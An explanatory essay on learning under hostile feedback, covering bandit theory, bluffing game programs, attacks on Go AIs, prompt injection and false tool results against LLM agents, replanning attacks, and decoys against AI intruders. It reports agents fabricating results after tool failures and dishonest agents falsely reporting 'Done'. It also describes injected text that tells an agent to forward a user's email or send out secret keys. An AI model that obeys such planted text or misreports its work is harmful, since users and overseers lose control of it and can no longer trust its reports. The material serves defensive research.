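Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found a simpler method with a better guarantee. Their learner works in periods, each typically several times as long as the last. It keeps trying every option, though it tries the ones that look bad only occasionally. Each period's estimates come only from the period before, so a burst of false feedback early on soon loses its influence.

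The older guarantee, from Lykouris and colleagues, multiplies the damage by the difficulty of the problem, while the newer one, from Gupta and colleagues, adds the two. The difficulty is 1 divided by the gap between the best option and the alternative, so for the two roads it is 1/0.1, or 10. With two options and 100 fakes, the older bound is 2 × 100 × 10 = 2,000, and the newer one is 2 × 100 + 10 = 210. Neither method requires an advance estimate of the number of fakes.

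Lykouris and colleagues also proved that any learner that does very well on uncorrupted results must, in some cases, lose an amount that grows in proportion to the corruption. Later work extended the theory to other kinds of choice. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists versions for pairwise comparisons, linked options and several learners working together.

These results are about the very long run. Gupta and colleagues chose large constants to make their proof work, and with those constants their method would use A and B equally often for more than a million convoys before favoring A. A practical version would need smaller constants and have a weaker guarantee.

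The guarantees also become useless if the opponent never stops falsifying reports. If it permanently turns one in six of A's successes into a failure, A's reported success rate matches B's, and the agent cannot distinguish the two roads using those reports, however many it receives.

### An opponent who never forgets

An opponent can defeat a learner without denying, delaying or falsifying its feedback. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proves this with an opponent who penalizes the learner in every later round for one early choice.

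Suppose the officer plans to send 1,000 convoys, each by a north road or a south road, and tosses a coin to choose the first convoy's road. The enemy sees which road it takes. If it goes south, he never attacks either road. If it goes north, he destroys every later convoy on either road.

If the coin comes up north, he loses the other 999 convoys. He receives prompt and accurate reports of every loss, but he can't use them because only the first decision mattered. On average he loses about 500 convoys, whereas an officer who always went south would have lost none. The total loss grows in proportion to the number of convoys, so the average loss per convoy never shrinks.

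Ordinary regret doesn't measure any of this. On each trip after the first, north and south were equally dangerous, so switching roads on that trip would not have helped, and the officer's regret is zero. Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the learner with an agent that made the best fixed choice from the start and faced the opponent's responses to that choice. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise argues that ordinary regret has no natural meaning when the opponent adapts.

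The proof works against any learner because, with K options, at least one has a probability of 1/K or more of being the learner's first choice, and the opponent punishes that one. But the opponent has to be chosen to suit the learner. An enemy who punishes starting with north does no harm to an officer who starts with south. The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible opponent, but it doesn't show that every adaptive opponent wins.

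Real opponents can punish a first mistake for a long time. British intelligence was careful with its double agents' reports because it could have permanently lost an agent if a single lie were exposed. An opponent can also do lasting harm without punishing past mistakes. If he runs a copy of Exp3, a standard method for bandit problems, he can set each option's loss equal to the copy's current probability of choosing it. An agent using Exp3 then drifts toward choosing uniformly at random and keeps losing, while an agent that stuck to any one option would lose very little in the long run.

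Learning becomes possible again if the opponent has a short memory and responds only to the learner's last m choices. The learner can repeat each choice for a long block of rounds and judge it by the block's average result, because only the first m rounds are affected by choices from earlier blocks. With blocks of the right length, policy regret over T rounds grows roughly as (m + 1) × T^(2/3). Against an opponent who remembers nine choices, that is about 100,000 after a million rounds, or an average of 0.1 per round. An air force that replaces whole units at once, as the Soviets did in Korea, may have a memory short enough for this method to help.

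| What the opponent does | Limit on the opponent | How regret grows over T rounds | Does the average vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays each result | At most d rounds | √((K + d)T) | Yes |
| Delays results and blends them | At most d rounds | √((d + 1)KT) | Yes |
| Fakes results | Total changes of C, with fixed true odds | K × C, plus a term that grows slowly | Yes, if C grows more slowly than T |
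| Reacts to the learner | Remembers only the last m choices | (m + 1) × T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Reacts to the learner | None | In proportion to T, in the worst case | No |

The last two rows refer to policy regret.

### How programs learn to bluff

In games with hidden information, a player's opponent tries to control what she infers from his moves. A small poker example shows why good players respond by randomizing. The pot holds 10 chips, and a player may bet 10 more. Her hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless. Her opponent folds whenever she bets if she bets only with the good hand, and he always calls if she always bets.

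She does best by bluffing with half of her worthless hands, which makes one bet in three a bluff. An opponent who calls wins 20 chips a third of the time and loses 10 the rest of the time. That averages zero, so he does equally well by calling or folding. He should call half her bets, because then her bluffs average zero too. She could publish her rule without harm, as the battleship captain could.

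A program can find such rules through self-play, playing against itself and shifting toward the decisions that led to wins. But the two copies can cycle through the same strategies. If one stops bluffing, the other learns to fold, which makes bluffing profitable again, which makes calling profitable, and so on. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) damps these cycles with regularization, a penalty that discourages one-sided play. Its program, Ataraxos, learns in large steps under a strong penalty early in training, then in smaller and smaller steps under a weaker one.

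Ataraxos also searches before each move. A separate neural network, trained on self-play games in which the hidden pieces are known, proposes likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces. The program plays out its candidate moves under each arrangement, estimates how well they turn out, and shifts its choice toward the better ones.

Obscuro, a program for fog-of-war chess, relies on search alone. In this variant, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) describe the program's method in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million. It samples a few hundred of them, builds a tree of possible continuations, and works out strategies for both players that neither could gain by changing.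 It repeats the last two steps until its time runs out. It can bluff because it considers what the opponent might believe and doesn't assume the opponent can see everything.

Randomness is useful only in moderation. Obscuro randomizes among at most three moves, and only when it calculates that doing so is safe. With this restriction, it scored 70% against a version of itself that randomized more freely.

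### Results against people

Programs surpassed the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em poker between 2017 and 2019, first with two players and then with more. A hold'em player has only 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, too many for the methods that worked for poker. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported that a program called DeepNash reached expert level by self-play without search. It ranked third on an online Stratego platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Ataraxos has since gone well beyond DeepNash's level.

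In Generals.io, armies spread across a grid in real time and each player sees only the area around their territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors to play this game, with a reward based only on winning or losing.

| Game | Program's opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
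|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog-of-war chess | Top-ranked human | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Fog-of-war chess | Humans of varying skill | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Fog-of-war chess | Previous best program | 834 | 133 | 33 |
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Stratego | Visitors to the 2025 world championship | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Generals.io | One of the two strongest humans | 189 | 67 | 0 |
| Generals.io | The other | 32 | 18 | 0 |

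The Stratego match was a fair test of whether a strong human can find a weakness. Niemeijer played his 20 games over three weeks, knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and earned extra money for each win or draw. Another former world champion considered this a large handicap for the program. Each turn in Generals.io lasts only half a second, which may favor a program for reasons unrelated to deception.

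Doubling Obscuro's thinking time helped it less as the time per move increased. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56% against a copy with half as much time, but with 16 seconds against eight, it scored 52%. Faster decision-making helps in this game, but the gain is small once the program has a few seconds per move.

All these programs learned or searched under rules that never change. The opponent can hide his pieces and make misleading moves, but he can't falsify the outcome, because the game in effect supplies an independent channel of information. When two Stratego pieces meet, both players see what they are. A fog-of-war chess player always knows which moves are legal. Generals.io has a public scoreboard, which the opponent can't forge, showing each player's total land and army. Its program uses the last 512 turns of these totals to judge whether the opponent is expanding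 or saving up for an attack.

Feedback was even more reliable in training. Ataraxos learned to guess hidden pieces by checking its guesses against the true arrangement, which a military commander can rarely do. The Generals.io simulator reproduced 10,000 real games exactly. Sokota and colleagues say their approach suits problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator, but few real conflicts have one.

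### Tricks that beat superhuman Go programs

Both players in Go see the whole board, so a Go program always has complete and accurate observations. KataGo, the strongest freely available program, became far better than any human by playing itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers trained to beat KataGo. They won more than 97% of games against it when it ran at superhuman settings, although they lost to amateurs.

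KataGo learned against an opponent that kept improving, but the attackers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could look up the copy's move in any position but couldn't see its weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attack worked when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. Training the attacker took about 0.1% as much computing as training KataGo.

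Wang and colleagues blocked that trick with a rule against early passing and trained a new attacker. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Even when it examined ten million positions before each move, it lost 72% of the time. Human experts learned this second trick and beat several other superhuman programs with it.

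In Boyd's terms, KataGo's observation was perfect but its orientation was faulty. It saw every stone but misjudged what the ring meant. Self-play had not corrected the fault, probably because a copy of KataGo had little reason to try a plan that is bad against almost any other opponent. A program can't learn about situations that never arise in its training, even from millions of accurate results.

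### Defenses and new attacks

Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to the program's training. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two others by training new attackers against each.

Their own version of the defense went through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program learned to beat the attacker. By the end, the program lost only a few percent of its games against the earlier attackers. New ones still beat it:

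| Defense | Type of new attack | Positions the program examines per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 version | Giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |

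KataGo needs to examine only about 64 positions per move to be superhuman, so it plays well above human level in all these settings. The two attackers that faced a program examining 512 positions per move needed about 5% or 6% as much computing as that program. To a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are just as easy to stop, but the program had learned to stop only the particular rings it had met.

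The third defense replaced the type of neural network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighborhoods, so they might miss a large ring. The project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that a program using a transformer, the type of network behind language models, was almost superhuman but still lost to the original attack. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is the more likely cause of the vulnerability.

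The defenses helped somewhat. More search made the attacks less successful, and the attacker that won 81% of its games took much more compute to train as the program looked further ahead. The tests also favored the attacker, because each program stopped learning before the final attacker began. When the program could learn from the latest attacker, it soon won more than 95% of their games. An opponent who can practice in private against a fixed copy therefore has a large advantage, while one who has to practice in real games would reveal his trick as he learned it.

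Their study still seems to be the most thorough published test, and it found no defense that held against a newly trained attacker. In July 2026, KataGo lost a match to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that Shin lost the first game and won the next two. He had a two-stone head start, and in the final game he had five hours on his clock while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

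That match provides little evidence about tricks. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), the final game was mostly a quiet contest over territory. The two stones put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start and he won by 11.5, so KataGo gained seven points on him but the game ended before it could make up the rest.

The Go results are a reason to be cautious about the other games. Ataraxos, Obscuro and the Generals.io program have beaten strong humans, but so had KataGo before anybody trained an attacker against it. Niemeijer played only 20 games, far fewer than a trained attacker would. A program that plays close to the ideal mixed strategy should have less to exploit, and researchers could test this by training an attacker against a frozen copy.

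### Does deception wear out when the target learns?

A target that meets the same deceiver repeatedly can study him. The Germans had this chance in the Second World War, when they saw a new Soviet radio deception about every two weeks. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect in simulation. In each of 400 rounds, an agent crosses a grid to one of five possible destinations while an observer watches roughly the first half of its path and guesses where it is going. Afterwards, the observer learns the whole path and the true destination and updates its model, and the agent learns how likely the observer thought each destination was.

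Cao and colleagues compared several kinds of agent:

- One used a fixed method for keeping its path ambiguous. It did well at first, because the observer had trained only on honest paths, but its routes hardly varied and the observer soon recognized them.
- One adjusted its route after each trip to counter the observer's latest guess. It also lost ground, because the observer had already updated its model by the time of the next trip. The agent was always preparing for the previous observer.
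- One also looked at how the observer's guesses changed from trip to trip, and adjusted its starting strategy to allow for the next change. It kept the observer less sure of the true destination than any other agent did, and paid for this with slightly longer paths.

A deceiver who only reacts is acting on old information, like the headquarters that always responds to where the attacker was. Anticipation makes up for this lag, as it did for the missile interceptor that tracked the age of its information.

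In a harder test, Cao and colleagues added pirates that headed for whichever destination the observer thought most likely. As the observer gained experience, the pirates caught every kind of agent more often, though captures rose most slowly for the agent that anticipated.

Regret helps to explain which deceptions stop working as the observer learns. Over many trips, the most common of five destinations must account for at least a fifth of them. An observer with vanishing average regret does almost as well as if it had always named that destination, so in the long run no deceiver can hold its accuracy below about 20%. Misleading deception, which makes the observer confident of a wrong answer, must therefore weaken until the observer is right at least that often. Ambiguity deception can keep working indefinitely, because if the agent picks its destination at random and the first half of its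 path is the same whatever it picked, an observer guessing from that half will be right one time in five, however long it studies.

Both sides in this experiment had better feedback than real opponents usually get. The deceiver saw exactly what the observer believed, which the Allies could only guess at when they tried to pin German troops in Norway. The observer always learned the truth afterwards. Without that feedback, or if the deceiver could fake it, the observer would have nothing reliable to learn from. The American analysts who still believed after the invasion of Czechoslovakia that the invented Soviet exercises were real could not have learned to distrust the next announcement.

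## What happens when an opponent writes what an AI agent reads?

An opponent can lie to an AI agent, or give it orders, by writing text where the agent will read it. An agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model starts from a user's request and picks a tool, such as a web search or an email reader. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model has already seen. The model then reads all of it and chooses the next step, repeating this until it considers the task done.

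Strangers write much of what an AI agent reads. Anyone can put up a web page, send an email or comment on a shared document without breaking into anything. An opponent who falsifies a pressure reading can only replace one number with another, but one who writes text can include instructions.

When a user asks an agent to book a hotel near the station, a hotel's page might list the distance as 200 meters when it is really 3 km. This is ordinary falsification, and the agent is still pursuing the user's goal but with false information, like the crew of the spoofed yacht. The page might instead include text directing any AI that reads it to forward the user's email to a certain address. If the agent treats this text as an instruction, the prompt injection has succeeded and the agent is now working for someone else. Checking a map would expose the false distance but not the injection, which makes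 no claim that a map could contradict.

### How often false results mislead agents

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents with false tool results that contained no instructions. They gave 14 models web search, a second AI model that summarized documents, and a program that ran calculations, then altered the part of each result that mattered. For example, a search for Germany's chancellor might return Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. They set the false answers in advance and didn't adapt them to the agent.

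| Tool | Agent repeats a plausible false result | Same, where the agent gets it right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of the middle column is reasonable, because an agent that doesn't know the answer has little reason to doubt the search. The last column is more worrying, though some of it is reasonable too, since a search result about a current officeholder may be newer than the model's training. But for search, the figure stayed above half even on facts that never change. All 14 models knew that the dog Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named a different animal after reading the altered results. Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, repeated about half of the plausible false search results, and 33% to 40% of those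 on questions they could answer alone.

Many of the agents detected that something was wrong. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the runs where these models reported a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and included the correct number 73% and 64% of the time. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user.

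The agents seem to have trusted the calculation tool's numbers because they came from a tool. Six models repeated 40.2% of its false numbers, but only 1.8% when the same numbers came from the user. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the 40.2% to 30.4% and hardly affected their accuracy when the tool's results were correct. The same instruction helped less with web search, where the rate fell from 75.4% to 70.0%.

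False results can be worse than none. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, kept an agent's instructions and tools the same and varied only what a search returned. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with honest results, 52.7 with no results and 2.8 with results from the wrong pages. The drifting boat did better with a position fix that was wrong by a constant amount than with no fix, because the false fix still followed the boat's movements, whereas pages about something else have no such connection to the right answer.

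Agents could recover from misleading results if they later received honest ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, scored 44.8 with honest results and 22.3 with none. When only the early results were misleading, it scored 39.1. It recovered most of what it had lost, but it needed honest evidence to do so, since noticing a conflict had not been enough in the Qwen models' false calculations.

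An opponent who can only block a tool may still cause an agent to report a false answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that invent a specific result after a tool call fails. A second model that compared the agent's work with the actual tool outputs reduced these fabrications and helped more agents recover.

### Fast, smart or secure?

Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier apply Boyd's theory to AI agents in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025). Boyd wanted pilots to get inside the adversary's loop by acting faster. Raghavan and Schneier argue that an AI agent's adversary is literally inside the agent's loop because he supplies its observations. Acting faster then doesn't help, and it can do harm by leaving less time for checks.

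Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, and nothing in it reliably marks which parts have authority. If developers put special markers around untrusted text, an attacker can write the same markers. If they train the model to rank instructions by source, he can claim that his text comes from a high-ranking source. An attacker can write any claim he likes, whereas physics limits how he can deceive a fighter pilot's radar.

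From this they derive a trilemma, in which an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent can't verify what it reads, a smart and secure one has to check everything slowly, and a fast and secure one must have deliberately limited abilities.

Speed doesn't help an agent if the opponent controls everything it observes, but usually the opponent controls only part of it. An agent that reads one dishonest page and nine honest ones can reject the lie because the other nine contradict it, and a fast agent can read those nine sooner. Comparing pages doesn't protect against prompt injection, because an agent that obeys instructions planted in one page has already acted, whatever the other nine contain.

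Raghavan and Schneier also write that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. A reader objected in a comment on their essay that people are unreliable too, yet shops and hospitals work fairly well. The reader is right in general, as the pipe with five gauges showed, but an attacker can keep trying. Suppose two models screen every incoming text and each misses 10% of injections. Even if their mistakes are independent, so that both miss only 1%, an attacker who can try 300 different versions gets at least one through about 95% of the time. Stopping a persistent attacker from doing serious harm therefore requires more than screening, such as a limit on how often he can try or on how much harm a success can do.

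### How often injected instructions work

Tests with fixed injections make agents look much safer than they are. By mid-2025 such injections had stopped working on the leading models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) then tested twelve defenses against attackers who revised their text in response, and the attackers' success rate rose from nearly zero to over 90%. Human attackers in a public competition also kept finding injections that worked. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from that competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

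Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent does a routine job, such as booking a tutoring session, and one tool result contains the attacker's text. The attacker wins if the agent's next step is a particular unrelated action, such as recording a blood pressure reading, with the right details. Sixteen AI agents searched for a text that worked, sharing notes and trying up to 320 versions per scenario. The table shows the results for the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon:

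| Model under attack | Scenarios lost within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

If every try against Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, 34% after 320 tries would mean roughly one in 800 per try. A single malicious email could have a better chance than that, because an attacker can practice on his own account first, much as the Go attackers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, and then send only the version that worked.

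The researchers probably raised the rates by switching off the defenses that normally surround the Gemini models and by making the attacker's goals harmless. With harmless goals, a model could not use its knowledge of security to recognize a dangerous request. The researchers defend this second choice by pointing out that an attacker can sometimes build a harmful result out of harmless steps.

The attackers also depended on feedback. As the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash never diverted Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries when the defender's reasoning was hidden, but it succeeded in 8% of scenarios when it could read the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning is an easy way to deny an attacker information about why the last attempt failed.

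The results also complicate the trilemma. Gemini 4 Argon was by far the hardest model to divert, so a smarter agent can be more secure. But it was also the best attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 27% of scenarios to an attacker of its own strength and 66% to Gemini 4 Argon.

### Defenses outside the model

Developers can also assume that the model will sometimes obey an injection, and limit what it can do. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defenses. Five of them kept the success rate of fixed injections close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. An adaptive attack then got through four of the five. The exception was Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use.

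*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examined Progent more closely. Progent reduced the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically against it did no better, at 2.6%. That attack used one handwritten template, which is a much weaker test than 320 revisions by a team of agents. In *SIEVE* (2025), an attacker who knew the rules of a different defense and could rewrite each text once succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 5.94% for a standard attack.

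With Progent's protection, the agent completed 28.5% of office tasks, down from 56.3%, and 20.8% of tasks in a messaging program, down from 47.5%. It also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

The agent became more secure by becoming slower and less capable, as Raghavan and Schneier would predict. Restricting an agent's tools also does little against false information, because an agent allowed only to book hotels can still book the wrong one.

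### Turning replanning against the planner

Some AI systems divide a task among several agents. A planner, itself a language model, assigns the steps. If a step fails, the planner reads the agent's report and makes a new plan. Replanning is useful when nobody can know all the steps in advance, but it also lets a dishonest agent fail on purpose and use its report to get the plan it wants. In one example, the agent's report leads the planner to run a program that sends the user's secret keys to an outside address.

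Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, built a system in which agents can trigger a new plan but can't send the planner text they have written. A failing agent can only choose from twelve fixed conditions, such as a missing file or a refused login. Even if it can choose any combination of them, it has only 4,095 possible messages.

The planner may then change the plan in seven ways, such as repeating a step, adding one or reassigning one to another agent, but it can't change finished steps. Ordinary software checks each new plan against permissions that the user and the system's operators set beforehand, and the user must approve any exception. A separate gateway blocks tools that the current step doesn't allow. The task ends after a fixed number of failures, so an agent can't make the planner replan forever.

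Mallick and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks that required replanning, with 14 goals for a dishonest agent. They compared it with Magentic-One, which has no defense, and with ControlValve, which decides before the start which agents may act and in what order. With the model gpt-5.6-sol, 820 attacks on each system gave these results:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with honest agents |
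|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 65% | 91% |
| ControlValve | 30% | 54% |
| Kaer, but with reports in free text | 24% | 74% |
| Kaer | 8% | 64% |

Kaer was both more secure and more useful than ControlValve here, so a better design can improve security and usefulness together, despite the trilemma. On deepseek-v4-pro, Kaer still stopped the most attacks, but it completed only 41% of tasks, fewer than any other system, partly because agents reported success on work that was wrong.

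The fixed conditions limit what an agent can report, but they don't make the report true. An agent can falsely claim to lack an ability, and the planner may then give its step to the agent the attacker prefers. Attacks with this goal succeeded 23% of the time. An agent can also skip its work and report "Done", so that no sign of a problem reaches the planner. That worked 34% of the time against Kaer and never against Magentic-One, whose planner reads every reply. Results from steps that seem to have succeeded still go to later agents, along with any instructions hidden in them.

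Mallick and colleagues closed much of this gap by having a language model check every result that an agent reported as a success. When the agent always claimed success, this check raised the share of attacks that failed from 86.6% to 96.8%. An attacker can also try to fool the checker, but the checker can only accept the result or pass on the same fixed conditions, which the agent could have reported anyway. This illustrates the reader's reply to Raghavan and Schneier. The planner, the agents and the checker are all unreliable, but the system is safer than any of them because simple software limits what their mistakes can do.

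Blocking the agents' words also blocks honest information. If an agent discovers that a sales figure is on a different web page, it cannot tell the planner which page, because none of the twelve conditions includes that detail. Kaer mostly failed at these tasks, while the version with free-text reports completed some of them.

The tests didn't include the most capable attacker that Mallick and colleagues describe, an agent that knows how the planner tends to respond to each condition. By repeatedly claiming that an input is missing, it might get the planner to send it other agents' results. The permissions and the limit on failures restrict how much it could collect, but nobody has measured the amount.

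### Decoys against AI intruders

Defenders can use false feedback against AI intruders. The need for such defences is recent. ARTEX, a free program that lets language models run break-ins, appeared in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which an AI model reads a web application's source code and plans fake pages and passwords for it. When a visitor uses one of these, or attacks a spot the model had flagged as probably weak, software sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

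| Intruder | Tasks | Real application broken into, no defense | With decoys and copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 20 | 15 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 ARTEX tasks in the middle row had no valid run with the defense, so that zero is based on 31 runs. In 26 of the 60 defended ARTEX tasks, the break-in worked on the copy, so the intruder saw real results of its actions, but on the wrong machine. The software typically identified ARTEX as an attacker after five or six requests, in less than half a minute.

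In the experiment, each intruder had its own connection, so the software never had to tell visitors apart. A real intruder could return from a new address and start again. Roh and colleagues also didn't test blocking the visitors they had identified, which might have protected the application just as well.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) compared decoys with an ordinary repair. When the application leaked a real key, a small model stole records in all 20 sessions. It stole none after the repair, and none when a fake key replaced the leaked one. The decoy also identified the intruder in 19 of 20 sessions. In another test, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key chose to use a fake one it found, and lost its access. People who run decoys usually assume that honest users never touch them, but that may not hold for AI users.

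Decoys that only tempt an intruder have to stay convincing, because the way to the real target remains open. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentSnare* that decoys fixed in advance influenced, on average, less than a fifth of an intruder's first 20 steps. Their system generates new files and records as the intruder explores. They paired 15 applications with four attacking models, and none of the 60 pairings led to a break-in at the real target in three attempts. Of the attackers' claims to have finished, 89.5% rested on evidence from the decoy.

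Intruders that spot one decoy may still believe another. In the study by Roh and colleagues, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in five of those it called another item a decoy in the same report. It made these errors despite instructions to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.8 had similar instructions and never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so this weakness varies between systems.

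Specific knowledge helps an agent recognize decoys more than a general warning does. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave AI intruders a guide to the telltale signs of well-known decoys. The intruders correctly identified 97% of the decoys, up from 19% without the guide, and mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Both groups had seen nearly the same evidence, so the guide mainly helped the intruders interpret it. The guide covered published signs, so it may not help against a decoy newly built for a particular application.

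Prompt injection is also becoming less useful to defenders. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes decoys from late 2024 that used hidden instructions to make AI intruders reveal themselves or sabotage their own attacks. Developers have since trained models to resist such instructions, which protects users' assistants from hostile web pages but also protects intruders' agents from defenders' decoys.

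## Would hostile feedback limit an advanced AI's skill at strategy?

Some writers on AI risk expect advanced AI to become good at almost everything, including strategy, because the world corrects mistakes. An engineer with false beliefs about steel builds bridges that fall down, and training changes a program that predicts badly. This argument assumes that feedback is reliable, but in a conflict the opponent supplies much of what an agent sees. Hostile feedback would probably limit what an AI knows about a particular opponent much more than it limits general skill. It wouldn't necessarily leave humans ahead, because they face the same problem.

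### Why capable systems might converge

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares compared capability to an "attractor well", a hollow that systems slide into from many starting points. He argued that systems can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different training tasks. These lessons share a simple logic, so a system that learns them on some tasks can apply them to others. But capability doesn't determine what a system is trying to achieve, and Soares sees no equally strong pull toward the goals its makers intended.

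Others dispute the claim about goals. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a 2025 review, describes the opposite view, that good goals carry over to new situations better than capabilities do. It also discusses two of Soares's critics, Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge. But an AI could be poor at strategy whether its goals are good or bad, so the claim about skill needs to be examined separately.

Soares expects an AI's most impressive feats to come without specific training, just as humans reached the moon although evolution had never selected for rocket engineers. If strategy works the same way, an AI could be good at it before ever facing an opponent.

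The rocket engineers did need another kind of feedback, however, which they got by testing engines. When an engine exploded, the failure was obvious. General intelligence let them learn from few tests, but they still needed those tests. A strategist also has to test his ideas, but his opponent may be able to manipulate the results.

Part of strategic skill is general, such as estimating probabilities, keeping reserves, randomizing when an opponent is watching, and doubting sources he controls. An AI could learn all of this from mathematics, games and history. The rest is knowledge of a particular opponent, such as what he has, what he believes and what he'll do next. The convergence argument is much weaker here, because a competent enemy may have more than one good option. In 1944 the Allies could have chosen to land in Normandy or the Pas de Calais, and general reasoning alone couldn't have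 told the Germans which. An AI would have to find out by observing its opponent.

### The case for a limit

Real strategic contests are rare. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026, Texas National Security Review) points out that developers would have to train a program that warns of nuclear attack on simulated data, because there is no large record of nuclear attacks. Conventional wars are more common, but they last for months or years and differ from one another. Governments also keep much of what they learn from them secret.

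Suppose one strategy wins 50% of the time and another wins 60%. An agent needs nearly 400 trials of each to have a good chance of telling which is better. A chess program can play 800 games in a morning, but no country fights 800 comparable wars, and its enemies would change their methods long before the experiment ended.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. They compare strategy with weather forecasting. A sophisticated model beats a simple one by a wide margin over a few days, but far enough ahead neither does better than the seasonal average. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive, whose decisions play out over years and depend on many other people.

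Long plans also make training harder. Suppose a program gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step carries a 10% chance of a mistake that makes success impossible. It gets the reward in 35% of attempts at a 10-step task, but in only about one in 38,000 at a 100-step task. In a game, the program can return to an earlier position and try another move. Barak and Edelman note that it can't do this in the real world.

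They support their view with test scores that Swedish men received when the army examined them:

| Occupation | Cognitive score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

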